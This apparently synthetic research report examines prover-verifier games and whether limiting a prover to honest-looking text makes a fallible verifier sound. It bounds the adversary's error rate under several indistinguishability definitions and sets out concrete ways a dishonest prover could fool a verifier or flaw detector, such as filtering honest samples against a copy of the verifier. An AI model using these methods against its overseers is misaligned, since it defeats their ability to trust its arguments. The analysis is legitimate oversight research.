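# Subtle errors in honest text and the limits of requiring a prover to be indistinguishable from honest writers

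## The proposal to hold a prover to honest-looking text, and the argument against it

In the theory of computation, a proof system has a prover, which supplies an answer and an argument for it, and a verifier, which accepts or rejects the argument. The verifier is usually weaker than the prover, able to check an answer it could not have found by itself. For example, a prover can claim that 8,633 is not prime and supply the factors 89 and 97, and a verifier that can only multiply can confirm this.

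Two properties make such a system useful. It is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a right answer, and sound if the verifier rejects every argument an allowed prover can produce for a wrong one. Checking claimed factors by multiplying them has both properties without any restriction on the prover. If the number is prime, no two whole numbers greater than one multiply to it, so no prover can supply factors that pass the check.

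AI safety researchers would like something similar for questions that no mechanical rule can settle, where the argument is a page of prose or informal mathematics and the verifier is a person or a trained language model. In that setting, it matters a great deal which provers count as allowed. One proposal is to allow only provers whose arguments look like honest human writing. The objection is that honest human writing already contains wrong arguments that readers accept, and a dishonest prover could use them.

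### Why a learned verifier cannot withstand every string

Developers don't write down the rule that a learned verifier follows. They show a neural network a finite set of labelled arguments and adjust it until its verdicts match the labels. This shapes its verdicts on arguments that resemble the training set but leaves its verdicts on nearly all other possible inputs more or less to chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 strings a hundred fragments long. An adversary needs only one that the verifier misjudges, and a verifier that misjudged one in a billion would still misjudge about 10^461.

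The first evidence came from image classifiers. In 2013, researchers found that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could change the label a network gave it. Many defences were then proposed, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. It also describes an artificial data set on which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate on ordinary examples was below one in a hundred million. Language models have proved no more robust, and *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls it unrealistic to require a perfectly robust verifier, whether model or human.

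If soundness against every string cannot be achieved, the obvious alternative is to require soundness against fewer provers. This means narrowing the threat model, the statement of what the adversary can and cannot do.

### How the class of provers shrank

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the starting point in machine learning, did not restrict the prover in this way. It took the prover and verifier from complexity theory and made both of them neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and rewards the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth. If x is the problem, z the prover's message and y the right answer, the verifier minimises the average of −log p(y | x, z), and the prover minimises the average of −log p(yes | x, z), where p is the probability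 that the verifier gives to an answer. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

Whether the game produces a useful protocol depends on who moves first. If the prover has to commit to a strategy before the verifier does, its best policy is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule, it can choose the rule "always output the answer to this one" without checking anything. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits to a rule first, without knowing the problem, and the prover then gives its best response, the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. So the adversary in this game can study a fixed verifier and look for its weak spots.

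Anil and colleagues' soundness condition covers any prover, and they came close to meeting it on toy tasks. In one, the verifier could look at only part of a 10-by-10 image, and the prover told it where to look. They then froze the verifier and optimised the messages directly against it. At least 99% of its "yes" answers were still right, compared with none for a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover. A message in that task is in effect a position in a small image, which gives an attacker far fewer options than a page of prose does. Even there, they acknowledge that the verifier might accept wrong proofs that are merely hard to find.

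Kirchner and colleagues narrowed the definition of soundness for language models, working on grade-school mathematics problems. They required the verifier to give a score of zero to any solution with a wrong final answer, for every problem and every prover in the same model family as the honest one. They wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training, so only attacks that such a system could mount were relevant. Neural networks would not meet even this condition exactly, so the researchers relaxed it further. In their experiments, the verifier has to withstand only a limited set of attacks that are relatively "close" to the honest prover, on the intuition that it should not miss small errors that make the conclusion invalid. They describe their test attacks as far from complete.

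The training set-up also encourages the prover to write like humans. While the prover learns to be convincing, it receives a small penalty for its KL divergence from the model it started as (the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two models give to the prover's text). That starting model had seen human-written proofs and derivations.

Kirchner and colleagues narrowed the attacks to concentrate on small errors, which are what the objection is about, so it would be unfair to say they assumed the problem away. The pure form of the proposal goes further and makes resemblance to honest text the whole threat model. The honest distribution gives, for each question, the probability that honest writers would produce each possible text in reply. Its support is the set of texts with a probability above zero, meaning everything an honest writer might conceivably submit. The indistinguishability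 restriction is the assumption, or the enforced rule, that a stated observer using a stated test cannot tell the prover's outputs from honest text.

The proposal is appealing because developers can collect, label and train on honest text, so a verifier has its best chance there. If the adversary has to write text that looks honest, the verifier no longer has to be right on all 10^470 strings. The hopeless worst-case problem then begins to look like the ordinary problem of being accurate on familiar material, although that accuracy is never quite 100%.

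### The same dispute over images

Researchers on image recognition had this argument years earlier. Most papers on defences in the 2010s assumed an attacker who receives a randomly drawn picture and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who such an attacker would be. They laid out five degrees of freedom:

- changes to a given picture that no person can detect
- any change that keeps the content of a given picture
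- any input at all that a person would take for a real one
- any input that carries a required content, as spam has to carry its advertisement
- any input whatever

They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, the tightest of these restrictions, and found no compelling case. The stock example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. The case for requiring inputs merely to look real was somewhat stronger, since one can imagine a television advertisement that quietly operates a voice assistant, or a disguise that has to get past both a camera and a guard. The restriction makes sense in these examples only because someone is present whose suspicions the attacker must not arouse.

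Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", which is closer to the subject of this report than their points about realism. The attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered picture and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary pictures, so every one was open to this attack, and several had increased that error while making the model more resistant to small changes. A single attempt succeeds only as often as the classifier errs on ordinary pictures. An attacker who can try ordinary pictures until one works, and then keep that one, does much better.

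Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented from this section in print. He argues that the volume of errors usually matters less in security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and transfer them from one model to another. Some artificial perturbations occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of images and still work nearly every time. The right trade-off then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's argument seems right, and it also applies to arguments in text. Even if honest writing contains accepted errors somewhere, an adversary has to be able to find them before they can be used in an attack.

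### The objection, step by step

1. Honest writers sometimes produce flawed arguments, including flawed arguments for wrong answers. (Empirical. How often will vary a good deal by field.)
2. The verifier accepts some of these. (Empirical, and it depends on the verifier.)
3. The restriction lets through any text that an honest writer might produce. (This holds or fails with the definition of "indistinguishable".)
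4. So the restriction lets through some flawed arguments that the verifier accepts. (This follows from the three claims above.)
5. An adversary can choose when to use them. (Partly a matter of definition, since the restriction might also limit how often a prover sends such a text, and partly empirical, since the adversary has to find them.)

If all this holds, the verifier is not sound, even against provers that never write a strange word.

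Let H(z | x) be the probability that an honest writer replies to question x with text z, and let the accepted-flaw rate b(x) be the sum of H(z | x) over all flawed texts z that the verifier accepts. Suppose b(x) is 0.01 and all of these texts argue for a wrong answer. Honest writers then mislead the verifier in 1% of replies. A prover that picks one such text and sends it every time raises the verifier's error rate on the question from 1% to 100%. The prover still passes a rule that only checks whether each text is in the support of the honest distribution, because honest writers sometimes produce that text too.

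A definition that required the prover to match the whole honest distribution, including how often each text appears, would prevent this. The prover could then send the flawed text only as often as honest writers do, so the error rate would stay at 1%. But someone would have to enforce the condition on frequencies, which can't be checked from any single text.

The other reply is to deny that the verifier accepts any flawed arguments. This is correct for some verifiers. A program that checks every inference of a proof in a formal language accepts no invalid ones, barring bugs. But such a program also rejects gibberish without the restriction, so nobody using one needs the restriction. The restriction matters only when the verifier is fallible, and it is hard to deny that a fallible verifier accepts some flawed honest arguments.

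### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries that share a stretch of border have the same colour. Alfred Bray Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics under Arthur Cayley at Cambridge, announced a proof in *Nature* in July 1879 and published it in full in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, a mathematician named Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. The Royal Society elected Kempe a Fellow in 1881. Kempe also published two simplified versions. These corrected some minor errors but not the fatal one, as the course notes *The Four-Color Theorem* record. The proof stood until Percy Heawood published a counterexample to its method in 1890.

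Most of the argument is correct. Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. We call it X, take it off the map, colour the rest with four colours, and put X back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for X. The difficult cases are those where the neighbours use all four.

Kempe's tool was the colour swap. A red country's red-green chain consists of that country and every red or green country that can be reached from it through other red or green countries. Exchanging red and green throughout the chain never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. Kempe's argument is valid when X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order. If the red neighbour's red-green chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping the chain's colours turns the red neighbour green and frees red for X. If the chain does include the green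 neighbour, it forms a closed ring with X that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue neighbour's blue-yellow chain cannot cross this ring, so swapping that chain's colours turns the blue neighbour yellow and frees blue for X.

The trouble comes with five neighbours, and Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, sets out the case in detail. Let the neighbours be A red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue, in order around X. In the hard case a red-yellow chain joins A to C, and a red-green chain joins A to D. Kempe reasoned as follows:

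1. The red-yellow chain walls B off from D. So one can swap blue and green in B's chain, which turns B green and leaves D alone.
2. The red-green chain walls E off from C. So one can swap blue and yellow in E's chain, which turns E yellow and leaves C alone.
3. No neighbour of X is blue any more, so X can be blue.

Either swap is fine by itself, but it leaves X with a blue neighbour, so both are needed. Both walls contain red countries, and they may cross at one. If they do, a green country in B's blue-green chain may border a yellow country in E's blue-yellow chain. The first swap turns the green country blue and the second turns the yellow country blue, so two blue countries now share a border. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

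Kempe's presentation may help explain why nobody saw the error for eleven years. Sipka points out that his sixteen diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, that none of them shows the argument applied to a map of any complexity, and that the rest is well-written prose. A reader who tried an example might still have missed the error, since the double swap works on many maps, including the first one Sipka uses to illustrate it. We don't know how many people went through the five-neighbour case line by line in those years. Often a proof is accepted because one or two people read it closely and the others trusted them.

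The flaw took up little of the text but was very serious. Appel and Haken, who proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, credit Kempe with correct proofs for two, three and four neighbours. To replace the faulty case, they examined some 1,500 arrangements of countries. Mathematicians are still looking for a simpler proof. The latest proof, which a team of six posted in March 2026, also relies on a computer (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

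There is also little doubt that Kempe acted in good faith, since he reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said that he could not repair it. His proof is therefore an honest text with a subtle error, meaning a local flaw that invalidates an argument while the rest reads as competent work, and capable readers accepted it. No test of whether a text looks like honest mathematics would have excluded it in 1885, because it was honest mathematics. An adversary who had noticed the crossing walls by then could have copied it word for word. This single case shows that experts have accepted flaws of this kind, but not how common such flaws are.

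Kempe's readers accepted a bad argument for a true theorem, so under a definition of soundness that depends only on answers, nothing went wrong. But Kempe's paper also supports the false claim that the double swap always leaves a properly coloured map. A prover asked in 1885 whether the recipe works on every map could have given the wrong answer, "yes", and sent Kempe's paper as the proof.

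## How much error each definition of indistinguishability allows

A rule that checks only for support would have let a prover in 1885 send Kempe's paper in every reply. Requiring the prover to match honest frequencies as well would have prevented this. Most rules that a developer might use fall between these two, and we can work out the highest error rate each one allows.

For one question and one verifier, let H be the honest distribution, as before, P the prover's distribution, and B the set of flawed arguments that the verifier accepts. The accepted-flaw rate b is then H(B), the probability that an honest reply falls in B. P(B) is the probability that the prover sends a flawed argument and the verifier accepts it, so an adversarial prover wants P(B) to be as high as the rule permits. The examples below set b at 1% and assume that every text in B argues for a wrong answer.

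The bounds describe an adversary that knows H and B perfectly. Real provers know less and will usually do worse. B also includes any gibberish that fools the verifier. Honest writers never send gibberish, so it adds nothing to b, but some of the rules let a prover send it.

### Same support

Under this rule, a single accepted flaw in the support of H is enough to raise the highest possible P(B) to 1. This holds for any b above zero, even if honest writers produce an accepted flaw only once in a billion replies.

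To enforce the rule, a developer would need to know the support of H, but nobody can list everything an honest writer might write. The natural substitute is an imitator, a language model trained to predict honest text, but a language model gives every string some probability. It writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Because an exponential is never zero, every possible next token gets a positive probability.

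*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. The word "than" can be split into tokens in several ways, but the program that prepares text for a given model always splits it the same way. The other splits never occur in the training data, however much there is, yet the model still gives them some probability. More training doesn't fix this. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning never reduces the probability of any sequence to zero.

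The reason is that training penalises a model, for each word in the training text, by −log of the probability it gave that word. The penalty would be infinite if that probability were zero, so training favours models that keep a little probability on every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution.

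If "support" means the imitator's support, the rule excludes nothing, not even gibberish. To exclude any text, it needs a probability threshold below which a text counts as one no honest writer would send.

### A perplexity ceiling

The usual threshold is on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average, over all tokens in the text, of −log of the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of ten means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

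With a ceiling on perplexity, the adversary can again send the same text every time, so the bound is 1 if any member of B passes. The value of b doesn't matter at all, because the text has to be predictable but need not be one that an honest writer would ever produce.

At least one member of B probably passes, because averaging hides local errors. Suppose a correct proof of 1,000 tokens averages 1 nat of surprise per token, which is a perplexity of 2.72. If one token is replaced with a wrong one to which the model gave a probability of one in a million, that token contributes 13.8 nats, but the average rises by only about 0.013, and perplexity goes from 2.72 to 2.75. (The tokens after the error may also become a little more surprising.) Honest proofs differ from each other by far more than that, so any ceiling that lets most of them through will also let this one through.

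*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for language models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type copies some arbitrarily long strings correctly and with near certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them is close to zero. In the paper's tests, one string was all zeros and the other was all zeros except for a one at the end. The paper examines a different use of perplexity, choosing between models, but perplexity fails there for the same reason, which is that one wrong symbol has little effect after division by the length of the text.

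Perplexity carries some information about errors. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) studied bugs and their fixes in ten Java projects and found that buggy code tends to be more surprising to a language model. Inspecting the most surprising lines was about as efficient a way to find bugs as using some well-known bug-finding programs. A ceiling on perplexity, especially one applied line by line, might therefore remove a good part of B. This helps against honest mistakes, but much less against an adversary, who needs only one member of B with low perplexity.

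A developer could instead reject a text if any single token in it is too improbable. Text generators already use such cut-offs to avoid writing nonsense. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much human writing these cut-offs would exclude by running fiction, news reports and Wikipedia articles through five open models. Allowing only the model's ten most likely tokens at each step excluded about 18% of the tokens the human writers had chosen, and allowing fifty excluded about 8%. The best cut-off they tried still excluded 4–5%.

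At a rate of 4%, an honest text of 1,000 tokens contains about forty forbidden ones. A rule with no exceptions would therefore reject nearly all long honest texts, but a rule that allows forty exceptions could easily let one wrong step through. The models were fairly small and none of the texts were proofs, so the rates for mathematics may well differ.

Hewitt and colleagues make the trade-off explicit by scoring a cut-off on a weighted sum of two losses: how much probability it removes from honest text, and how much it leaves on text outside the true support. The developer chooses the weights. Neither loss depends on whether an argument is correct.

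### A limit on the density ratio

Neither rule so far accounts for how often the prover sends each text. The simplest way to do so is to require that the prover send no text more than C times as often as honest writers do, that is, P(z) ≤ C × H(z) for every text z. Summing over the texts in B gives P(B) ≤ C × b. The adversary can reach this limit by sending each text in B exactly C times as often as honest writers do and sending sound arguments the rest of the time. If C is 10 and b is 1%, the highest possible error rate is 10%. Once C reaches 1/b, which is 100 here, the rule allows an error rate of 100%.

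Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, from a paper for a 2016 workshop, obey a limit of this form. Taylor designed them for a different problem, stopping a capable AI system from pursuing an imperfectly specified goal by bizarre means. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was, and every other action drops to zero, so C is 1/q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the resulting limits on expected cost: at most 10 times that of the ordinary distribution for a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. If each text in B has a cost of 1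 and every other text has a cost of 0, this is the bound C × b.

The guarantee holds whichever texts are in B, which is valuable because developers don't know which texts those are. (If they did, they could correct the verifier.) No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. If P(z) is above C × H(z) for even one text z, then z might be the only member of B, and the error rate would be more than C times b.

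MIRI also notes that the guarantee is only as good as the distribution of ordinary actions, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Long arguments have a problem similar to the second. Suppose that a wrong conclusion needs three flawed lemmas, and that the prover sends each lemma as a separate reply with its own limit of C = 10. If each lemma from an honest writer has an independent 1% chance of being flawed and still accepted, all three are flawed and accepted one time in a million. The prover can raise each chance to 10%, and the chance for all three to one in a thousand. That is 1,000 times the chance with honest writers, so the limit has to apply to the argument as a whole.

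A density ratio would also be hard to check from the outside. The probability that an honest writer produces any particular page is far too small to estimate by counting how often the page turns up. A developer can build a prover that obeys the limit, as Taylor did, but can't confirm that someone else's prover does.

### A limit on total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and H is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If this distance is at most e, the gap for B is at most e, so P(B) ≤ b + e. The adversary reaches this limit by moving a probability of e from sound arguments to members of B. With e at 5% and b at 1%, the highest error rate is 6%.

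Of the five definitions, this one comes closest to the everyday meaning of "cannot be told apart". Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin and shows an observer one text, from the prover on heads and from an honest writer on tails. Even an observer who knew both distributions exactly could guess the source correctly with a probability of at most 1/2 + e/2. For a distance of 5% that is 52.5%, barely better than guessing blindly. (An observer with limited ability might do no better than that against a prover much further away.)

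A total variation limit of e allows the same extra error however rare honest errors become. Suppose better refereeing cut b from 1% to one in a million. Under a density ratio of 10, the adversary's maximum error rate would fall from 10% to one in 100,000. Under a total variation limit of 5%, it would fall only from 6% to about 5%. With these limits, the density ratio allows less error whenever b is below about 0.56%.

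### A limit on KL divergence

KL divergence is the measure developers use most often, usually in a training penalty like the one Kirchner and colleagues gave their prover. Here it is the average of log(P(z)/H(z)) over the texts the prover sends. The divergence can be at most k nats, and this limit determines how high the prover can make P(B).

Write p for P(B). The total divergence is the sum of three costs:

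- the cost of putting a total probability of p on B where honest writers put b
- the cost of changing the relative frequencies of the texts inside B
- the cost of changing the relative frequencies of the texts outside B

None of these can be negative. An adversary that cares only about p avoids the last two by keeping the honest proportions both inside and outside B. This leaves an equation with two outcomes:

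k = p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The equation has no closed-form solution for p, but a computer can solve it instantly. When b is 1%, a limit of 0.14 nats allows an error rate of 10%, 1 nat allows about 36%, and 1.6 nats allows 50%. At p = 1, the second term disappears and the first becomes log(1/b), which is log 100, or 4.6 nats, so a limit that high lets the adversary send an accepted flaw every time.

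A divergence of 4.6 nats is very small for a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, it comes to less than 0.005 nats per token. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applies the same arithmetic to a filter that discards some of a model's output. If the filter keeps at least a fraction ε of the samples, it raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n for a document of n tokens, because the increase of at most −ln(ε) applies once to the whole document. Similarly, the adversary here adds divergence once, by choosing to write flawed arguments, and then writes exactly as honest people who write flawed arguments do. A developer who looks at the average divergence per token will see a value close to zero.

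The distribution that achieves this is H restricted to B, with the probabilities scaled up to add to one. Kim and colleagues use the general fact that, of all distributions that always land in a given set, the original one restricted to that set is closest to the original in KL divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines training a model on a yes-or-no reward minus β times the model's KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible model's odds of earning the reward are e^(1/β) times the starting model's. Dymetman is concerned with rewarding correct answers, but the formula applies equally to a prover rewarded for landing in B. If the starting model is a perfect imitator and b is 1%, a β of 0.25 gives an error rate of about 36%, and a β of 0.1 gives 99.6%.

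A KL limit rules out the simplest attack, which is to send one text z every time. The KL divergence of that attack is log(1/H(z)), which is large because honest writers almost never produce any particular page word for word. At 1 nat of surprise per token, it would be about 1,000 nats for a text of 1,000 tokens, though less for a famous proof that many people copy out. To stay within 4.6 nats, the adversary has to vary its flawed arguments as much as honest writers vary theirs.

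Ordinary training may not find such a strategy. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, as is usual, weakening the penalty tends to push it towards a few outputs. Such a prover would differ from honest writers by more than the minimum, and its repetition might make it detectable. Some recent work drops the penalty altogether, so a prover that always sends the same successful text does as well in training as one that varies its arguments.

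Reducing the honest error rate b lowers the adversary's error rate less than proportionally. With a limit of 1 nat, cutting b from 1% to one in a million would make honest errors 10,000 times rarer but lower the adversary's error rate only from 36% to about 9.5%. To err with certainty, the adversary would need 13.8 nats, only three times as many as at 1%, because each tenfold reduction in b adds just 2.3 nats.

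Pinsker's inequality is the standard way to turn a KL limit into a total variation limit, which allows the simpler bound b + e. It limits total variation to at most the square root of k/2 (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). For 1 nat, that gives 71%, and so an error rate of up to 72%, which is valid but twice the exact figure. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 5% in this way, a developer would have to hold the divergence of the whole text to 0.005 nats.

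### The five definitions compared

The table also shows what happens when honest errors are much rarer, and whether a prover could send "gibberish", meaning text that an honest writer would produce with probability exactly zero. The perplexity row assumes that some member of B passes the ceiling.

| Rule for the prover | Highest error rate | With b = 1% | With b = one in a million | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
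| Same support | 1, if b is above zero | 100% | 100% | never |
| Perplexity ceiling | 1, if any member of B passes | 100% | 100% | if predictable enough |
| Density ratio at most 10 | 10 × b | 10% | 0.001% | never |
| Total variation at most 5% | b + 5% | 6% | 5% | up to 5% of replies |
| KL divergence at most 1 nat | solution of the KL equation | 36% | 9.5% | never |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | solution of the KL equation | 100% | 38% | never |

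The table shows that, with the same honest writers and the same verifier, "indistinguishable from honest text" can allow an error rate of 6% or of 100%, depending on the definition. It doesn't show that total variation is stricter than KL divergence in general, because the limits (10, 5%, 1 nat) are arbitrary.

Total variation and support restrict the prover in nearly opposite ways. Under a total variation limit of 5%, the prover may, 5% of the time, send a nonsense string that happens to fool the verifier. The error rate stays at or below 6%, but some of the errors are the kind the restriction was supposed to prevent. The support rule forbids such strings, which might satisfy someone who worries only about strange inputs, but the prover can still mislead the verifier every time with ordinary-looking mistakes. A developer could impose both rules, which would keep the error rate at or below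 6% and prevent gibberish.

Bounding either the density ratio or the KL divergence achieves both on its own. If H(z) is zero, the density-ratio limit C × H(z) is also zero, and a prover that sent z with any positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an advantage of KL divergence over total variation.

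The protection is weaker when an imitator stands in for H, since the imitator's probabilities are never zero. Suppose the imitator gives each token of a twenty-token nonsense string a probability of 1 in 50,000. A prover that always sent this string would have a KL divergence of about 216 nats from the imitator, far beyond any of the budgets above. But KL divergence is an average, so a prover with a budget of 1 nat could still send the string in roughly one reply out of 200. A density ratio limit of 10 would cap the probability of sending it at about 10^−93, which is negligible in practice.

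The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Averaging log(H(z)/P(z)) over honest texts, instead of log(P(z)/H(z)) over the prover's texts, gives a measure that only penalises the prover for failing to produce things that honest writers produce. A prover 1 nat away by this measure could have an error rate of 65% and send gibberish in more than half of its replies. Developers minimise this version of the divergence when they train a language model to predict text, so a model with a low training loss covers honest writing well but may also produce text that honest writers wouldn't.

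### Picking a flaw from honest samples

An adversary can get close to these limits without writing anything. It collects n honest replies to the question, or n samples from a good imitator, and sends one that is in B. If none is, it sends one at random. If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being in B, the chance that none of 100 is in B is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the adversary succeeds about 63% of the time.

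A dishonest prover doesn't need to understand what is wrong with the argument it sends. If it knows the right answer and has a copy of the verifier, it can throw out the samples that reach the right answer, run the verifier on the others, and keep one that passes. Goodfellow's condition that attackers must be able to find the errors is therefore easy to meet when b is 1%, because finding one takes about a hundred tries.

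Engineers call this procedure best-of-n sampling and normally use it to improve a model's answers, choosing by a quality score instead of by membership in B. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. To see why, suppose that every text has a different score, and let u be the fraction of honest texts that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random text, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1). The divergence is therefore log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u under that density, which is −1/n. For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

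Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), which is its value when the good output is always chosen, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh later proved the upper bound under weaker assumptions.

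The adversary's case resembles the counterexample, because the adversary only sorts texts into those in B and those outside. Putting 63% into the KL equation gives a true KL divergence of 2.3 nats. No other strategy reaches 63% with a smaller divergence, since this one keeps the honest proportions both inside and outside B. If the adversary also ranked the texts by how confidently the verifier accepts them, with no ties, the divergence would rise towards 3.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact when all the scores differ and no single text is likely to appear twice among the samples.

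The same prover has a density ratio of at most 100, because it can't send a text more often than that text appears among 100 samples. Its total variation distance from honest writing is about 62%, twelve times a limit of 5%. Mroueh's bound on total variation for best-of-100 with any scoring rule is about 94%. If developers could measure these distances, one who set a limit of 4 nats would accept this prover, while one who set a limit of 5% on total variation would reject it.

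An adversary that wants more than a 63% chance can keep drawing until it finds a text in B. This takes 100 draws on average and produces exactly the distribution with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Kim and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, developers cannot in general train a standard language model to produce such a restricted distribution exactly, so drawing and discarding has an advantage over training. But the number of draws it needs depends heavily on b. If b were one in a million, the adversary would need a million draws on average, and its chance of finding a text in B among 100 draws would be one in 10,000. The KL divergence required for certain success would only triple. Rarer flaws therefore protect a verifier much more because they are harder to find than because they make the prover look unusual.

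## Who does the distinguishing, and where the errors fall

A limit on KL divergence or total variation restricts how far the prover's writing can be from that of honest writers, whether or not anyone could notice the difference. Enforcing the limit requires a person or program that can notice it, with limited skill and a limited number of texts. "Indistinguishable" therefore has to be defined relative to an observer, and the choice of observer determines whether the restriction has any effect on flawed arguments.

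### No test, or no efficient test

Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if no test, however slow, can tell which of them a text came from noticeably better than by guessing. This means that their total variation distance is close to zero. They are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can do so. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Statistical indistinguishability implies computational indistinguishability, but the converse does not hold.

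*Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple construction that shows the gap between observers with unlimited time and efficient ones. Suppose a program writes honest arguments, making its random choices with 10,000 coin flips. An impostor flips only 256 coins and uses a cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom generator to stretch them into 10,000 bits that no efficient test can tell from real flips. The impostor can write at most 2^256 different texts, while the honest program may write far more. An observer with unlimited time could list the impostor's texts and recognise them. An efficient observer can't, because an efficient test that separated the two programs would also separate the generator's bits from real coin flips.

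Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on these functions. Cavalar and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient test can verify that samples came from a given program, provided the program's output has enough randomness. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient test is always available. Honest prose has plenty of randomness, so as long as cryptography works, we shouldn't expect an efficient test to confirm that a prover matches honest writers.

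The impostor may still be harmless despite a large statistical distance from honest writers, as long as the tests include one that detects flaws. If an efficient program can recognise flawed arguments, the impostor's flaw rate must be almost exactly that of honest writers, because otherwise counting flaws would tell the two apart.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes this dependence on the tests explicit. It deals with predictors, such as a program that estimates each patient's chance of falling ill. A predictor passes if no test in a chosen class can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predicted chances. Applied to a prover, the condition is that for every test A in the class,

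|Pr[A outputs 1 on a text from P] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a text from H]| ≤ ε

The class might contain every efficient program, or just one tired referee with an hour to spare.

### When the tests include a flaw detector

Suppose the class includes a test that outputs 1 on every flawed argument and 0 on every sound one. The condition then requires the prover's flaw rate to be within ε of the honest rate. If 3% of honest arguments are flawed and ε is 1%, at most 4% of the prover's arguments are flawed.

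This doesn't limit P(B), the rate of flawed arguments that the verifier accepts. If the verifier catches two-thirds of the honest flaws, b is 1%, but the prover could choose all of its 4% from the kinds that the verifier misses. To hold P(B) to b + ε, or 2%, the class must also include a test that outputs 1 when the detector finds a flaw and the verifier accepts. This is a small extra requirement, because anyone who can run the detector and the verifier can run the combination.

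If no test in the class detects flaws, the flaw rate can be anything. *Informed oversight*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an extreme example. Suppose the good outputs are the strings that a one-way function produces from inputs beginning with 111. An overseer who sees only the string can't tell whether it is good, even if the overseer is cleverer than the writer. A writer who sent only bad strings could look just like one who sent only good ones.

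The writer in that example can solve the problem by sending the input too. Arbital also considers the reverse goal, where the writer should send a random string and must avoid strings the function produces from certain inputs. A comment on the page points out that one can then prove a string is bad by showing the input, but there is no short proof that a string is good. Most informal arguments are like this. Heawood needed only one map to show that Kempe's method fails, but nothing that short could have shown readers in 1885 that a proof of many pages contained no error.

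Real detectors are somewhere in the middle. Suppose one flags 60% of honest accepted flaws and mistakenly flags 10% of everything else. With b at 1%, it flags 10.5% of honest texts. If the prover's flaws are like the honest ones, each extra percentage point of flaws adds half a point to the flag rate, so keeping that rate within one point of the honest rate keeps P(B) to at most 3%. But an adversary that can predict the detector could send only accepted flaws, chosen so that the detector flags 10.5% of them, which matches the honest rate exactly. A detector's record on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well it works against flaws an adversary has chosen.

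### The charge of circularity

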